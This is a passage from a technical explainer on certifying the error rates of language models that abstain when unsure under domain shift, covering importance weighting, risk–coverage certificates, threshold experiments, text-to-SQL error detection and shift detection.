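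Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this limit in *Certify or Refuse*. Their result holds even if the developer can assume covariate shift and knows that no input is more than B times as common in the new domain as in the old one, where B is at least 2. Suppose the developer wants a selective risk of at most 50% and a coverage of at least 50%. For any valid procedure, with any amount of labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled data from the new one, there are situations where this target is achievable but the procedure fails to certify it at least half the time, so certifying achievable targets reliably requires a further assumption about the shift.

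### Reweighting familiar examples

Importance weighting makes calibration examples count more if their kind is more common in the new domain:

w(x) = (probability of x in the new domain) / (probability of x in the familiar domain)

weighted risk = Σ w(i) × wrong(i) / Σ w(i), with both sums running over the answered examples.

Here wrong(i) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the system answers all 500 calibration examples. Fifty of them have a weight of 8.2 each, and the system gets ten of those wrong. The other 450 have a weight of 0.2 each, and it gets 15 of those wrong. The ordinary error rate is 25/500, or 5%. The weighted rate is (10 × 8.2 + 15 × 0.2) / 500, or 17%.

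The estimate is also much less certain, because it rests mainly on 50 examples. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 500² / (50 × 8.2² + 450 × 0.2²) ≈ 74.

The 500 examples are worth about 74 equally weighted ones. As a rough guide to how much this raises the upper bound on the error rate, 25 errors in 500 answers give a 95% bound of 6.9%, while four errors in 74 give about 12%. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that the effect depends on how unevenly the weights are spread among answered inputs. Large weights on questions that the system declines do little harm.

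In practice, the developer must also estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell familiar text from new text, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being new, that input gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. This works poorly when the domains are easy to tell apart. Passage length alone separates most SQuAD questions from most TriviaQA questions, so almost every SQuAD example would get a weight near zero, and the result would depend on a few examples with unusually long passages. Reweighting also can't account for new text that has no counterpart in the familiar data.

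### Certifying a useful amount of coverage

A system can keep its selective risk low by answering almost nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore require a certificate to guarantee both a selective risk of at most α and a coverage of at least β on the new domain. If the procedure cannot guarantee both, it returns a refusal.

Their practical version assumes that the developer can divide inputs into K groups in advance, with a constant weight w within each group. It estimates each weight as the group's share of new inputs divided by its share of familiar ones. Each answered calibration example contributes w × (1 − α) if it is wrong and −w × α if it is right. Selective risk is at most α when the average contribution is zero or less. At α = 0.1, nine right answers offset one error of equal weight. The procedure computes an upper bound on this average, adds an allowance for errors in the weights,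 and uses unlabelled new inputs to compute a lower bound on coverage.

The difficulty depends on the slack s, the gap between the required coverage and the highest coverage possible at that risk. Up to constant factors, the smallest slack that the data can support when the weights are known is

s ≈ (1/κ) × √(β/n) + √(β/m).

Here n is the number of labelled familiar examples, m is the number of unlabelled new ones, and κ is how far the error rate exceeds α on the last inputs the system could accept. Halving the slack requires four times as much data of both kinds.

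Certification requires far more data when the weights must be estimated. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. Their procedure issued certificates in 583 settings with known weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. Both promises held in all of these settings. In one setting, the known-weight version always succeeded with 16,384 examples, while the estimated-weight version needed 1,048,576. This 64-fold gap overstates the effect of estimating weights, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Even with 1,048,576 examples, the estimated-weight version's success rate fell from 100% with four groups to 72% with eight and zero with 16.

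Less conservative methods were unreliable. One that used the estimated risk and coverage without a safety margin issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but its failure rate was significantly too high in 662 of them. Weighted conformal prediction, which does not jointly guarantee selective risk and coverage, issued certificates in 40 settings, and its failure rate was too high in all 40.

They also ran the procedure on real text, using SQuAD as the familiar data and NewsQA as the new domain. The targets were a selective risk of at most 10% and a coverage of at least 60%, with 95% confidence. An answer counted as right if its F1 was at least 0.5. The procedure refused in all 1,000 resampled runs with each model, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

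Labelled NewsQA questions later showed that the target could not be met. At 10% risk, the estimated maximum coverage was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even at 20% risk, DeepSeek could answer only about 53% of the questions. The refusals were therefore correct, but they are weak evidence for the procedure because it also almost always refused in the simulations. The method without a safety margin issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the answers were wrong.

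### Certified thresholds under several kinds of shift

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer certifies a threshold on available data and then applies it to other data without correction. The researchers studied language models that return a probability for each of a fixed list of options. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, including news classification and science questions.

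The nine shifted tests included bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, news articles with skewed class proportions, and familiar questions with a misleading option added. Three training runs per model gave 27 tests at each target. The certified thresholds came from fixed-sequence testing with exact binomial bounds at 90% confidence. The calibration data combined familiar examples with examples from two known OOD datasets.

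The table gives results at a 10% target. A violation is a test in which the selective risk exceeded 10%.

| Method | 0.6B: violations | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: risk | 4B: violations | 4B: coverage | 4B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
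| Conformal sets with one option | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

The learned score is a logistic regression on the top probability, the gap to the second option, the entropy of the probabilities and the number of options. On the smaller model, it and MaxProb ranked answers about equally well (average AURC 0.228 and 0.229), but a threshold on the learned score carried over better to new tests, with a third as many violations. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one MaxProb threshold cannot suit tasks with very different numbers of options.

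The conformal sets did badly partly because they promise something else. Their target concerns all questions, including those on which the system abstains.

Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on familiar data and another on the known OOD data, then used the stricter one everywhere. This reduced the learned score's violations to three for the smaller model and two for the larger. They found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. None of these counts guarantees that the error rate will hold in a new domain.

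A 5% error target was mostly out of reach when thresholds were certified on familiar data alone. Certification required an observed error rate below about 2 to 3%, and in most runs no threshold met this requirement. The resulting systems had few violations of the target because they answered almost nothing.

### Catching errors by discarding correct answers

Sometimes a developer has examples from the new domain, but the confidence score is too weak for the developer to make good use of them. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) studied models that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They fine-tuned T5 and Llama 3 models and tested a prompted GPT model.

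For the fine-tuned models, the uncertainty score was the highest entropy at any token, on the assumption that a query is only as reliable as its weakest token. The best of three selectors modelled these scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for correct queries and one for errors, and rejected a query if its score more likely came from the error curve. The selector was fitted on one part of the shifted test data and tested on the rest, so it had access to data that a developer facing unknown OOD data would lack.

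The table shows results for T5 with 3 billion parameters. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Shift | Correct without selector | Errors caught | Correct queries discarded, share of all queries | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 44.4% | 32% | 17% |
| New query structures | 73.8% | 60.8% | 33.5% | 51% | 20% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 85.2% | 17.0% | 22% | 49% |
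| Clinical questions, some unanswerable | 71.2% | 91.9% | 8.6% | 65% | 4% |

On new databases, the selector caught an average of 80% of errors across all models and tests, but it also discarded more than 60% of the correct queries. The share of questions that received a correct query fell from about 62% to 25%.

A high rate of caught errors can be misleading when the model is often wrong. In the test with longer queries, 72% of the queries were wrong without a selector, so the 15% of errors that the selector missed still made up half of what the system returned. Abstention on tweets failed for the same reason.

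The clinical test went much better, probably because the databases and query structures changed less. It also contained questions the database could not answer, which the selector caught more easily than wrong queries for answerable questions.

### Detecting the shift, labelling a sample or refusing

Detecting a severe shift is the least demanding precaution. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, each stream of inputs switched to new data after 200 familiar items. When all the later items came from a new domain, a detector that tracked their distance from familiar data raised an alarm in 97 to 98% of streams, usually within about a dozen items.

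The same detector missed almost every change in class proportions, because each input still looked familiar. A detector that compared how often the model predicted each label caught 95 to 99% of those changes, after about 36 items, but raised false alarms in 6 to 10% of streams without a shift. No method that uses only inputs and predictions can detect a change in which answers are correct.

A model's answers can still be unsafe after an alarm, even if the threshold for answering is made stricter. Saeed and colleagues tightened the threshold after each alarm. On MMLU, this reduced the share of streams with a selective risk above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Stopping altogether is safer, but it loses any correct answers the model would still have given.

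Labelling a sample from the new domain restores the ordinary binomial guarantee, without any assumption about how the domains differ. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the developer only needs labels for questions that the system would answer. If the observed selective risk is 5%, about 120 labelled answers are enough to promise a selective risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence, since six errors in 120 give an upper bound of 9.6%. If the observed risk is 8%, the developer needs about 650 labelled answers.

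Certifying a threshold on a small sample gives mixed results. After adapting two models to new tasks, Saeed and colleagues used 160 labelled examples per task to certify a threshold for a target error rate of 10%. On customer requests with 16 options, the larger model answered 67.0% and got 3.5% of those wrong. On the 77 banking intents, neither model could answer anything. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered 1.2% and got 40% of those wrong (two errors in five answers). The smaller model also missed the target on the original tasks, where 11.6% of its answers were wrong.

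The labels used for certification must be separate from any used to retrain the model or fit its confidence score. With only a few hundred labels, there may not be enough for all of these uses. Retraining may be the better choice if the model is too inaccurate for any threshold to give useful coverage, as Llama was on NewsQA.

Refusing to automate the new domain is reasonable until enough labels exist, and it can also help produce them. If people answer every question after an alarm, a developer can use their answers to measure how often the system would have been right at its current threshold. In normal operation, people see only the questions on which the system abstained, so the developer needs to keep sending them a random sample of the questions it answered to measure how often it errs on those.
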